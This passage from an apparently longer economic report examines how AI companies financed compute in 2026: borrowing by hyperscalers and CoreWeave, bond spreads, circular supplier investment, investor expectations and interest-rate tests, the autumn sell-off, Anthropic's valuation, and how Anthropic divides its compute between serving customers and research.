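### How much AI companies borrowed in 2026

Estimates of AI-related borrowing in 2026 range from about $500 billion to $850 billion, largely because they count different companies. *The Economist* counted nearly $850 billion by mid-October. The table uses its figures, with the amount for the last group calculated by subtraction.

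| Borrowers | Borrowed in 2026 by mid-October |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $214 billion |
| SoftBank and SpaceX | $91 billion |
| Chipmakers and their suppliers | $84 billion |
| SPVs for data centres | $79 billion |
| Ten listed companies that mainly rent out AI computing | $57 billion |
| Oracle | $25 billion |
| Other equipment makers and US electricity utilities | about $300 billion |

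Without the last group, the total is about $550 billion, close to the $500 billion that technology companies borrowed from January to September, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* cites a Reuters count, based on LSEG data, of more than $500 billion by 2 December. The Reuters count must cover fewer borrowers or kinds of debt than *The Economist*'s, since it is lower even though it includes seven more weeks.

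The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, had borrowed $279 billion by then, more than 2.5 times what they raised from bonds in all of 2025.

Some of this borrowing, such as what utilities borrow to maintain the grid, would have happened without AI. The borrowers in *The Economist*'s count borrowed only about a quarter as much in 2023, so their annual borrowing has risen by roughly $640 billion, and AI probably explains most of the increase. Even the lowest count of borrowing is nearly five times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August. Lenders are therefore relying mostly on other businesses' profits or on AI revenue that doesn't exist yet.

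JPMorgan Chase expects about $5.5 trillion of capital spending on AI by 2030, with debt paying for three quarters of it.

### What lenders charge

A bond's yield is the annual return for someone who buys it at today's price and receives every payment. If the price falls, the yield rises, because the buyer pays less for the same payments. The spread is that yield minus the yield on a government bond that matures at about the same time. It mostly measures how much extra return investors want for the risk that the company won't pay.

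The table's yields are for 1 December and come from the German market report *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, which took them from a single unverified source. The changes in spreads come from the Reuters analysis.

| Borrower | Yield | Rise in spread over three months, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.5% | 0.15 (median for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) |
| Nvidia | 5.6% | 0.30 (median for chipmakers) |
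| Oracle | 8.7% | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave | 16.2% | 5.57 |

Amazon's yield was only about 0.6 percentage points above that of comparable US government bonds. Hyperscalers pay much more to borrow than they once did, and The Straits Times reported in October that Meta had to offer more than 7%. But the US government was then paying over 5.3% on ten-year bonds, the highest rate since 2002, because of inflation, war and, some analysts think, competition from AI companies for the same lenders. So for the strongest companies, recent doubts about AI have added little to the cost of borrowing.

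Borrowing costs for weaker companies have fallen and risen again within a year. Applied Digital, which builds data centres, paid 10% in November 2025 on bonds for a site that CoreWeave would rent, and 7% on similar bonds in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). In September, investors in another CoreWeave site wanted 9.25% (赵, *AI算力融资正被重新定价*).

Higher interest rates raise the revenue that chips have to earn. If a company borrows $10 billion for chips that last five years, the chips lose an average of $2 billion in value a year. To cover that loss and 5.5% interest, the chips have to earn about $2.6 billion in the first year, before electricity and staff. At 16.2% interest, they have to earn about $3.6 billion, roughly 40% more.

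### CoreWeave

CoreWeave borrows money to buy Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres and rents them to AI developers and larger cloud companies. It is a hard case for the premise about capital because its sales are growing fast but it is still losing money.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Interest | $0.64 billion | $0.85 billion |
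| Debt at the end of the quarter | $35.6 billion | $46.9 billion |

CoreWeave's revenue grew a little faster than its interest costs, but its debt rose by $11.3 billion in three months. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion for the year, almost three times its expected revenue. It had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue, some of which depends on data centres it still has to deliver.

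CoreWeave earns enough to pay its lenders for now, but not enough to pay them and also replace its chips as they age. In the third quarter, its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $2.26 billion, more than two and a half times its interest bill. Subtracting depreciation (the annual loss of value that accountants record for equipment) and other costs left an operating profit of only $207 million, a quarter of the interest bill.

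Lenders became much more cautious in the autumn. CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, and that yield had risen to about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By early December some of its bonds yielded nearly 18%. CoreWeave would pay the higher rate on new unsecured loans, not on money it has already borrowed. Its third-quarter interest works out at roughly 8% a year on its average debt.

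Investors can insure a bond against default with a credit-default swap. At the start of December, insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about 11.7% of the insured amount per year. If a default cost lenders 60% of their money, that fee would just cover expected losses if the chance of default were about 19% a year, or roughly two in three over five years. Sellers also want to be paid for taking the risk, so they probably think default is less likely than that.

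CoreWeave responded by changing how it borrows. It doesn't intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026). It has raised $4.2 billion from convertible notes, can sell up to 35 million new shares, and expected about $9 billion in deposits and advance payments from customers within three months. Its chief executive expects advance payments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending in 2027.

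CoreWeave could still borrow against specific contracts. At the start of December, lenders offered more than $10 billion for a loan of about $4.35 billion to buy Nvidia chips for a contract with Meta. CoreWeave agreed to pay about 3 percentage points over a benchmark interest rate, slightly less than it had first expected, according to another market report, *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. Its new unsecured debt would have cost roughly twice as much.

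### Whether debt suits chips and research needs shares

A common view is that companies should borrow for chips and buildings, which lenders can seize, and sell shares to pay for research, which may leave nothing to seize. CoreWeave's loan for chips it would rent to Meta cost less than its unsecured bonds, which seems to support this view. But the collateral may not explain the whole difference, because Meta would also be paying rent on the chips.

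Data-centre bonds help to separate the two. *Rechenzentrums-Anleihen* (2026), which draws on the Reuters analysis, reports that spreads on bonds for a campus that CoreWeave rents rose by 2.9 percentage points in three months, compared with 0.61 points for a site that Amazon rents. Lenders had a claim on the data centre in both cases. In September, bonds for the CoreWeave site yielded 9.25%, about 2.7 percentage points above the average for bonds with the same credit rating. The rating agency S&P named dependence on a single tenant with weak credit as a key risk.

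Collateral also has little value if nobody can use it. S&P downgraded another data-centre project after grid-connection delays pushed its Chicago opening back to 2028.

Lenders seem to care more about who will pay the rent than about what collateral they could seize. The largest cloud companies borrow most cheaply even though they usually pledge no assets to back their ordinary bonds. Collateral matters more for weaker borrowers, and it helps most when a financially strong customer has promised to use the equipment.

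The idea about shares is also only partly right. Meta and Alphabet are selling shares to build data centres. Anthropic plans to spend the money from its share sale on compute, staff and general expenses, but doesn't say how much will go to research and how much to serving customers. Borrowing to buy chips also leaves a company more cash for research.

Lending only for chips doesn't protect lenders from the risks of research. CoreWeave has a contract worth about $22 billion with OpenAI, which can pay over the long run only if its models keep attracting customers or investors. If OpenAI's research disappoints, CoreWeave's lenders may lose money. Its shareholders would take the first losses, but CoreWeave has so much debt that losses could quickly reach the lenders.

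### Circular financing

Several of Anthropic's new shareholders also sell it chips or cloud services, or supply the companies that do. Nvidia invested $10 billion in Anthropic and $3 billion in Meta, both of which spend heavily on chips. Critics of such circular financing argue that it inflates demand.

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends all the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue, but that is the same $10 billion it invested, so in effect it has spent $4 billion making chips and exchanged them for shares. If the AI company succeeds, the sale was very profitable, and if it fails, the chipmaker gets nothing back for its $4 billion. The revenue reported at the time of sale is the same in both cases, so an investor can't tell them apart from that revenue alone.

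The best reply is that suppliers in many industries finance their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, for example, and the buyers still want the cars. A supplier may also know better than a bank whether a customer can use its product well. By this reasoning, demand for AI chips is real as long as people eventually pay for the services that run on them.

One test of the two views is whether outsiders would have invested on the same terms. At Anthropic they did, with public investors buying about three times as much as the suppliers at the same $83 a share. Google's $10 billion and AMD's purchase also each fulfilled part of an earlier promise, so not all of the placement was new support. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom showed interest in up to $5 billion of Meta's $37.5 billion offering. Anthropic and Meta could both have bought many chips without the suppliers' money.

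The case that Nvidia is inflating demand is stronger for its guarantees than for its share purchases. The guarantees cover up to $300 billion, far more than the share purchases, and they help customers who might otherwise have to pay much more for financing or buy fewer chips. A carmaker that lends to its customers can absorb some bad loans because those customers mostly lose their jobs at different times. AI companies would probably get into trouble together, and Nvidia would then have to pay on the guarantees while its own sales were falling. Nvidia may be rich enough to cover those payments, but the guarantees still bring forward chip sales that lenders would not otherwise have financed as cheaply.

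### Limits on lending and how losses could spread

Banks, insurers and bond funds usually limit how much they lend to one borrower or industry, so that a single failure can't ruin them. When many reach their limits, a company has to find new lenders or offer higher interest, even if its business hasn't changed. Chris Della Fave of the advisory firm Post Oak Group estimates that AI accounts for a quarter of new corporate bonds, up from 4% two years earlier. Goldman Sachs expects technology companies to borrow $1.2 trillion in 2027, more than twice what they borrowed in the first nine months of 2026.

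Companies have looked for lenders who can still take on more of their debt. About 30% of the bonds that the five largest cloud companies issued in 2026 were in currencies other than the dollar. Private lenders such as Apollo have arranged other loans and passed some of them to insurers, including their own.

SPVs can make a lender's limits less effective. Suppose a $50 billion fund may lend at most 2%, or $1 billion, to any one borrower. It holds $600 million of Meta's bonds and $300 million of bonds from each of two SPVs that depend on Meta's rent. If the fund applies the limit to each issuer separately, all three holdings are allowed, even though together they leave it with $1.2 billion that depends on Meta's ability to pay. The fund would be $200 million over the limit if it counted the SPVs' debt as Meta's.

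Financial trouble at one AI company would probably spread to others through its contracts. If OpenAI's revenue fell well short and it could not raise more money, it might try to reduce or delay its payments for compute. CoreWeave would then have less money for its own lenders and for the companies that own its data centres. Some of those owners have no tenant except CoreWeave, so the pension funds and insurers that hold their bonds could lose money. Nvidia might have to pay on its guarantees. Lenders would also charge other AI companies more, including some with no link to OpenAI.

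Investors reacted this way on a small scale in early December. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's run rate was about 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. Anthropic's shares barely moved the next day, but CoreWeave's fell by almost 8%, even though CoreWeave hadn't announced any loss of business.

Larger losses might not spread through the whole financial system, because only about 15% of AI-related bonds issued in 2026, by value, were rated below investment grade, and the largest cloud companies have profitable businesses outside AI. But *The Economist* reports that the five largest have agreed to about $1.2 trillion of leases that haven't started, which they would generally have to pay for whether or not customers want the capacity. A long slump could therefore weaken even the companies that investors now regard as safe.

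The chips would still work after a default. New owners could buy them cheaply and rent them out for less, so an AI company with plenty of cash might be able to run more experiments for a while. The damage to AI research would come later, when companies had less new computing power because nobody had paid to build it.

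## How investor expectations change the timing

A data centre that opens in 2028 needs land, a power supply and chip orders in 2026 or 2027, so investors' expectations about future profits affect how much compute researchers have and when they get it.

### How a belief becomes compute

Suppose an AI company's revenue doubles every year, and this year's revenue would pay for $10 billion of compute. From revenue alone, the company could afford $20 billion of compute next year and $40 billion the year after. If investors expect the growth to continue, they may give it $40 billion this year in exchange for shares, and the company can order that compute two years earlier.

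The company gets that head start only once. If investors keep funding four times what revenue could pay for, the company stays two years ahead, but its spending still only doubles each year. Spending outgrows revenue only while investors are becoming more optimistic. If they later refuse to add anything, the company must either cut its spending by 75% or hold it flat for two years until revenue catches up. Progress could then slow sharply even if revenue keeps doubling.

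AI capital expenditure is close to $1 trillion a year, nearly ten times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. If their revenue tripled every year, it would reach that level in about two years. This comparison is rough, and it overstates how much of the spending depends on investors' expectations of future growth, because many other businesses use the same data centres and the chips keep working for several years.

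Expectations can also lead to new compute through contracts, before any money changes hands. A cloud company can show a customer's contract to its lenders and start building. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That is nearly 13 times its annual revenue at the early 2026 rate, and Anthropic has to pay it however its business does. Cancellable and planned contracts would nearly double the sum.

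### Beliefs that come true and beliefs that overshoot

An expectation is partly self-fulfilling when acting on it makes it more likely to come true. Suppose investors expect an AI company's revenue to be twice what ordinary spending would produce, so they fund twice the ordinary spending. The extra money buys compute, which improves the models and serves more customers. How much revenue rises as a result depends on the elasticity of revenue to spending.

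Suppose investors expect revenue to double and fund a doubling of spending. If the elasticity of revenue to spending is 0.5, revenue rises by only 41%. Investors who then expect 41% and fund the company accordingly get 19%, and after another round they get 9%. Their optimism raises revenue for a while, but by less than they expected, and it gradually fades. If the elasticity is 1.2, doubling spending raises revenue 2.3-fold, and investors who act on that result get 2.7-fold. Revenue then exceeds each forecast, which makes investors more optimistic in the next round.

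The two cases differ in whether the long-run elasticity of revenue to spending is above or below 1. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, it exceeds 1 under the same condition that makes the acceleration self-sustaining, provided that the core loop cannot sustain itself alone. Nobody has estimated that condition in full, so investors can't rely on an existing estimate to tell which case they are in. The two cases also look alike in the first year, because revenue rises after spending does in both.

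Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. If investors refuse to fund a large training run, the company releases a weaker model and earns less, and the investors may conclude that they were right.

Investors can also be right about how much AI will earn but wrong about when. Suppose a company owes $12 billion a year in rent and interest and expects large revenue in 2028 to cover it. If the revenue arrives in 2030, the company has to find $24 billion elsewhere to cover the two-year delay. Shareholders can wait, but landlords and lenders may insist on being paid on time. Disappointment is therefore more likely to lead to a bust when companies have financed their spending with debt and long contracts.

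The International Monetary Fund worries about a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected. Share prices would fall, debts would be harder to repay, and companies would not receive the revenue they had promised each other. Google and Amazon would be exposed to much of this through Anthropic alone, because they own some of its shares, supply its compute and resell its models.

### After a bust

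Mint's *The AI boom now runs on debt* suggests that the infrastructure left after the boom could be cheaper and more accessible. How much this would help AI research depends on how long the equipment lasts. Buildings and grid connections can last for decades, and fibre-optic cable from the late-1990s telecoms boom carried internet traffic long after some of its owners went bankrupt. AI chips, however, lose most of their value within a few years.

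Most chips would still be running two years into a bust. Suppose an industry has doubled its chip purchases every year for five years, each chip lasts five years, and purchases then stop. Because most of the chips are new, about 90% still work after two years. But if purchases had kept doubling, the industry would by then have had four times as many chips as when purchases stopped, so it ends up with less than a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had.

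Much of an AI company's knowledge can survive if the company closes. Anyone can still use a published algorithm, and a trained model is a file that a new owner can copy and run. Researchers can take their skills to another employer, although it might take years to rebuild a team that worked well together. Unpublished results may be lost unless a buyer acquires them.

A half-finished data centre produces nothing, and a chip factory that was never built for lack of orders can't make chips when demand returns. Investors who lost money may also refuse to fund the next large project, even if it is better than the last one. These setbacks would delay the economic loop for several years but affect the software loop less.

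### Two ways to model investment

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, investors react to what AI can already do and do not calculate future profits. Spending on AI grows at a moderate rate until AI can do a certain share of economic tasks. The modeller chooses this threshold, which is a few percent by default. Spending then grows much faster until it reaches a ceiling.

In such a model, later spending depends heavily on the date of the trigger. If spending grew by 20% a year before the trigger and 100% a year after it (invented figures), a one-year delay would leave spending 40% lower at every later date until spending reached the ceiling.

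*GATE* uses a single imaginary planner instead of a trigger. The planner divides the world's output between consumption and several kinds of investment, including compute and research on hardware and software. Compute trains and runs AI, which takes over a growing share of tasks. This raises output, so the planner can invest more. The planner chooses how much to consume and invest over time to maximize the total value people get from consumption, giving less weight to later consumption.

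In the baseline, the planner knows exactly what each investment will lead to, so it starts investing long before AI has automated much. Adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly, strengthen the case for starting early. Suppose they rise with the square of the number of chips added in a year. If adding ten chips in one year costs an extra 100, adding five in each of two years costs an extra 50 in total. So a planner who knows that the world will need many chips spreads the purchases out instead of waiting for evidence of what AI can do.

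Under GATE's default settings, optimal AI investment is already tens of trillions of dollars a year in 2025. Actual AI capital expenditure in 2026 was close to $1 trillion, or about 1% of world output.

This gap could mean that investors are too cautious, but there are several other explanations. Real investors don't know what AI will be able to do, and Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment. GATE has an optional setting that lets investors' beliefs change as they see results. The planner also counts benefits to everyone, whereas an AI company receives only what its customers pay, and competition lowers its prices. The planner can redirect the whole world's output, while companies have to persuade lenders who already hold a lot of AI debt.

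GATE may also be too optimistic about AI. It leaves out the availability and quality of data, and it assumes that enough compute and better algorithms will automate one task after another. If data or physical work limits AI, the planner's enormous investment would be a mistake. The gap is therefore weak evidence that companies should spend more.

Spending in 2026 looked more like GATE than like Davidson's model in that companies ordered data centres years in advance, based on what they expected AI to do. But they reacted to recent news much more than a planner with perfect foresight would, since such a planner never learns anything new.

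### Waiting for cheaper chips

An AI company that expects chips to keep improving has a good reason to wait. Suppose chips deliver 40% more computing power per dollar each year. A company that postpones a $10 billion purchase by a year can then get the same computing power for about $7.1 billion. The company saves $2.9 billion, plus $0.8 billion in interest if it would have borrowed at 8%. Buying now pays only if the chips would earn more than $3.7 billion in their first year, after electricity and other running costs.

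Better algorithms make it even more attractive to delay a training run, because the company can later reach the same capability with less compute. Waiting also lets the company see whether customers want the current model before it pays for a larger one.

But a company that waits may lose customers to its rivals. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by about four months. If a company postpones a new model by a year, free alternatives could overtake its existing one.

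Competition can push companies to spend more than would be profitable for them as a group. Suppose two companies would each earn $10 billion if both waited. If only one spends heavily, it earns $15 billion and the other earns $2 billion. If both spend heavily, each earns $5 billion. Each company earns more by spending, whatever its rival does, so both spend and earn half of what they would have earned by waiting. Companies can therefore spend heavily even if they expect the industry's total profits to be modest, as long as each believes that falling behind would be worse.

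Scarce capacity also favours early buyers. If there are too few power connections or chip factories, a company that waits for a lower price may get nothing. UBS analysts estimated in November 2026 that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected for 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If that happened, companies that had already secured sites would have an advantage.

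### What Anthropic told investors about its strategy

According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. The company also warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that do not adopt similar ones.

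Mowshowitz goes further after a close reading of the public filing, saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. This is a commentator's summary, and most companies describe their research as essential when they are selling shares. But Anthropic had already used the phrase in *When AI builds itself*, where a timeline of how the company works ends with a stage called "Closing the loop", in which agents could become capable enough to build and train models. The timeline marks this stage with a question mark and gives no date.

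If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's shareholders are paying for the automation of AI research as part of the business plan, whether or not they believe it will work. The filing also gives them reasons to hesitate. In it, Anthropic warned that AI progress might soon accelerate and that its use of AI in research could make models improve faster than its safety measures.

Investors can do little to change Anthropic's plan by voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can generally elect most of the board. Investors therefore influence the pace of research mainly through the price they will pay for shares.

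Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. Mowshowitz interprets the company's position as accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others, but wanting any slowdown to cover the whole industry. This is consistent with a company preferring a slower race but expecting to lose if it left the race.

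### Whether interest rates reveal what investors expect

People who buy AI shares may expect explosive growth or only expect to resell the shares at a higher price. Some economists have looked for evidence in the bond market instead. In the best-known paper of this kind, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them.

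Someone who expects to be rich in 20 years has less reason to save today, because an additional dollar will matter less to them by then. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct in 20 years has no reason to save for that date. In both cases, people lend less and want to borrow more, which raises interest rates.

A standard formula expresses this as

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *p*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the expected annual growth of consumption, *p* is the annual risk of extinction, and *γ* measures how quickly an additional dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1. If people expect growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If they expect growth of 10% instead, it is 11%. If they expect growth of 2% but a 5% annual risk of extinction, it is 8%.

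Chow and his co-authors used survey data on inflation expectations from many countries to calculate real rates, and found that long-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. In an earlier version of the argument, published in January 2023, they concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect either outcome within about 30 years.

The test is much less sensitive when investors are unsure. If investors see a 20% chance that AI will make everyone ten times richer in 30 years than they would otherwise have been, and *γ* is 1, a dollar paid in that richer future is worth a tenth as much to them as a dollar paid without AI's gains. This lowers the price of a bond that pays out in 30 years by 18%, but raises its annual yield by only about 0.7 percentage points. A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years has about the same effect. If investors were certain of the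 tenfold gain, the yield would rise by almost 8 points. Low rates are therefore strong evidence against a widespread belief that transformation is nearly certain, but only weak evidence against a belief that it has a one in five chance.

Some people might also respond to AI by saving more. A programmer who expects to lose their job has a reason to build up savings, even if the economy is about to boom. So does anyone who thinks people without capital will be left behind once machines do most of the work. Their saving would push interest rates down. The size of the effect depends on who owns the wealth, which the formula ignores by treating everyone as one average person.

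Traders may not correct a mistaken interest rate quickly either. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction can profit by betting that bond prices will fall, but only if other investors come to share that fear while there is still time to spend the money. Until then, the bet could lose money for years, even if the prediction about AI is right.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at shorter periods, measuring how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected government bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

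If Chow and his co-authors are right, a fall in yields means that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or enormous abundance were less likely. Bond prices respond only to news that surprises investors, so even an impressive new model could lower yields if they had expected a better one. The releases may also have made some investors worry about their jobs and buy safe bonds. There were few releases in those two years, and over several weeks a central bank decision or an employment report can move yields more than an AI model does.

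### High interest rates in 2026

The high yields on US government bonds in the autumn of 2026 may reflect inflation rather than the expectation of transformative AI that Chow and his co-authors link to high yields. The 2026 yields are nominal, so they include compensation for inflation. If a bond yields 5% and investors expect 3% inflation, the real yield is only 2%. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) describes persistent inflation and the first interest rate increase by the US Federal Reserve since 2023.

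Inflation-protected bonds remove that problem, but real yields can still rise when companies compete for lenders, even if no lender expects explosive growth. American companies outside finance issued $940 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first ten months of 2026, a third more than in the same period a year earlier, largely because of AI. This borrowing does reflect what the companies expect, but they need not expect explosive growth either. A company has reason to borrow at 5.5% if it expects its chips to earn somewhat more than that, or to keep it from falling behind a rival.

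The markets on 4 December show how hard it is to separate these influences. Technology shares fell after a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.09% to 5.01%. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* attributes the fall in the yield to investors moving from shares into safer bonds and to a report that day that the US economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of more than 80,000. Someone applying the interest-rate test could instead take the lower yield as a sign that investors had become less hopeful about AI.

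### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Share prices respond more directly to expectations about AI companies, and in the autumn of 2026 they moved violently.

| Date in 2026 | News | Reaction in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| September | Amodei calls for slower AI development | AI and chip shares fall worldwide, but chip shares recover within about a week |
| 5 November | Democrats win the US midterm elections | The Nasdaq Composite index falls 5.5% |
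| 19 November | Anthropic lists on Nasdaq | Anthropic closes 17% above its offer price while US indexes hit seven-month lows |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as chief executive | Nvidia rises 31% and the wider market rallies, but Anthropic falls |
| 24 November | Investors return to their doubts about AI spending | Anthropic closes below its offer price |
| 4 December | The *Wall Street Journal* reports OpenAI's revenue shortfall | The Nasdaq Composite falls 2.4% |

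The fall in AI stocks on 5 November had more to do with building data centres than with the quality of AI. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters had backed limits on data centres. Investors thought the new Congress could slow construction, and they also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. AMD fell 15% during the day, CoreWeave 12% and Nvidia 9%.

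Limits on construction should make existing data centres more valuable, because they would face less competition. CoreWeave already owns many chips, so the fall in its share price suggests that investors cared more about its ability to borrow or finish new projects. The cost of insuring its debt also rose to a record. Investors could therefore have still believed in AI's long-term value while selling shares in companies that needed new data centres and loans.

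Some kinds of AI progress also hurt AI-related shares. Earlier in 2026, memory-chip shares fell after Google Research released TurboQuant, a way to run AI models with far less memory. Moonshot's inexpensive Kimi K3 model set off another fall in July. Neither sell-off implied that investors had become pessimistic about AI's capabilities, but better algorithms could still reduce investment in hardware, at least until cheaper AI brings in more users.

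### What Anthropic's valuation implies

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion before its listing. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 October, dates the higher estimate to about a week earlier and places the fall after Anthropic disclosed some of its finances at an investor event. Yeni Şafak dates the higher estimate to mid-August. The fall came as investors learned that Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter, and the technology sell-off made them more cautious.

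Investors don't have to expect explosive growth to value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion or $2 trillion. Suppose they want a return of 12% a year for five years and expect the company to be worth six times its annual revenue at the end. At a starting value of $1.5 trillion, annual revenue would have to grow from a third-quarter run rate of just under $70 billion to about $440 billion, or about 45% a year, assuming Anthropic issues no new shares. At $2 trillion, it would have to grow about 54% a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter.

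By this rough calculation, the loss of half a trillion dollars reflects a moderate change in expected growth. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A more cautious investor might expect Anthropic to be worth only three times its revenue, which would double the revenue it needs. Still, investors could have paid either price while expecting Anthropic to become a very large technology company in an otherwise ordinary economy.

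Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong in November even though the market was falling. Investors ordered more than $500 billion of shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic's banks used an option to buy additional shares, which brought gross proceeds to $93.5 billion. Orders exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order tend to ask for more. Many also hope to sell quickly after the first day's rise.

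That rise was brief. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. By 24 November they had fallen to $81.91, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. Some critics blamed the way Anthropic and its banks had distributed the shares, and a Bloomberg analyst thought selling more shares to meet demand might have hurt the price. Facebook's shares also fell below their offer price within days of its 2012 IPO, and the company later became one of the most valuable in the world.

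After the fall, Anthropic was still worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. It kept the money it had raised, so it could still pay for the compute it had planned to buy. The fall hurts companies that have yet to sell their shares more, especially OpenAI. Anthropic's lower price gives OpenAI's prospective investors a reason to offer less, and OpenAI needs the money sooner.

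Such a fall could lead to further falls, with the economic loop running in reverse. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, Fiona Cincotta, a market analyst at StoneX, says that a slower data-centre build-out would slow Anthropic's development, which would reduce its future revenue and so its valuation. A lower valuation would then make it harder to pay for more data centres.

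A weak model can start the same process. According to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*, the *Wall Street Journal* attributed much of OpenAI's stalled revenue to the weak debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2. On 4 December, AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia each lost about 8% of their value, although Nvidia's fall also followed a difficult congressional hearing for Huang. One company's disappointing product may have made it more expensive for others to raise money.

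None of this had yet reduced the supply of compute by much. On 17 November, 12 days after the largest fall in technology shares, Nvidia reported that its revenue had grown by 103%. Its customers had ordered the chips behind that revenue earlier, when investors were more confident. If doubts about AI persist, chip orders and construction starts will probably weaken during 2027, leaving researchers with less new compute from about 2028.

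## What the money buys for AI research

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion from customers and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. For the economic loop to work, enough of that spending has to go to research, and Anthropic has to be able to turn more money into more chips, experiments and research labour.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic disclosed the cost of serving paying customers. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated how the company used the rest of its compute.

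| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

By this estimate, about two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and internal use. Some of that isn't AI research, since internal use includes employees asking Claude for help with office work.

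Customers now pay for most of this research. In the first half of 2025, training, research and internal use cost slightly more than Anthropic's entire revenue, so investors had to fund them. A year later, these costs were about 36% of revenue. After paying for customer service capacity, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic had $10.8 billion left, or about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. Research compute, salaries and other costs exceeded that by $693 million, which was the operating loss.

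Research compute spending, however, rose only about fivefold while revenue rose fourteenfold, so each 1% rise in revenue went with a rise of roughly 0.6% in research compute spending. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumes that both grow at the same rate. If the 0.6% relationship persisted, the economic loops would be 40% weaker, and the threshold for *y* in the earlier worked example would rise from 0.5 to about 0.83.

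This relationship probably won't last. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it planned most of what it used in early 2026 when it was much smaller. Spending then began to catch up. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts compute and infrastructure costs at $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. These costs rose more than 75% from the second quarter, while revenue rose 47%, but some of the increase in costs was due to higher prices.

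### Experiments and final training runs

Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, or 10%, went into final training runs. It based the estimate on press reports of the company's total compute spending and on the likely cost of its released models' final runs. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, producing artificial training data, basic research and similar work. Epoch AI later looked beyond OpenAI and again found that final runs account for a minority of research compute spending.

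The 2024 split may be out of date because OpenAI has grown so much. It committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That total includes compute for customers.

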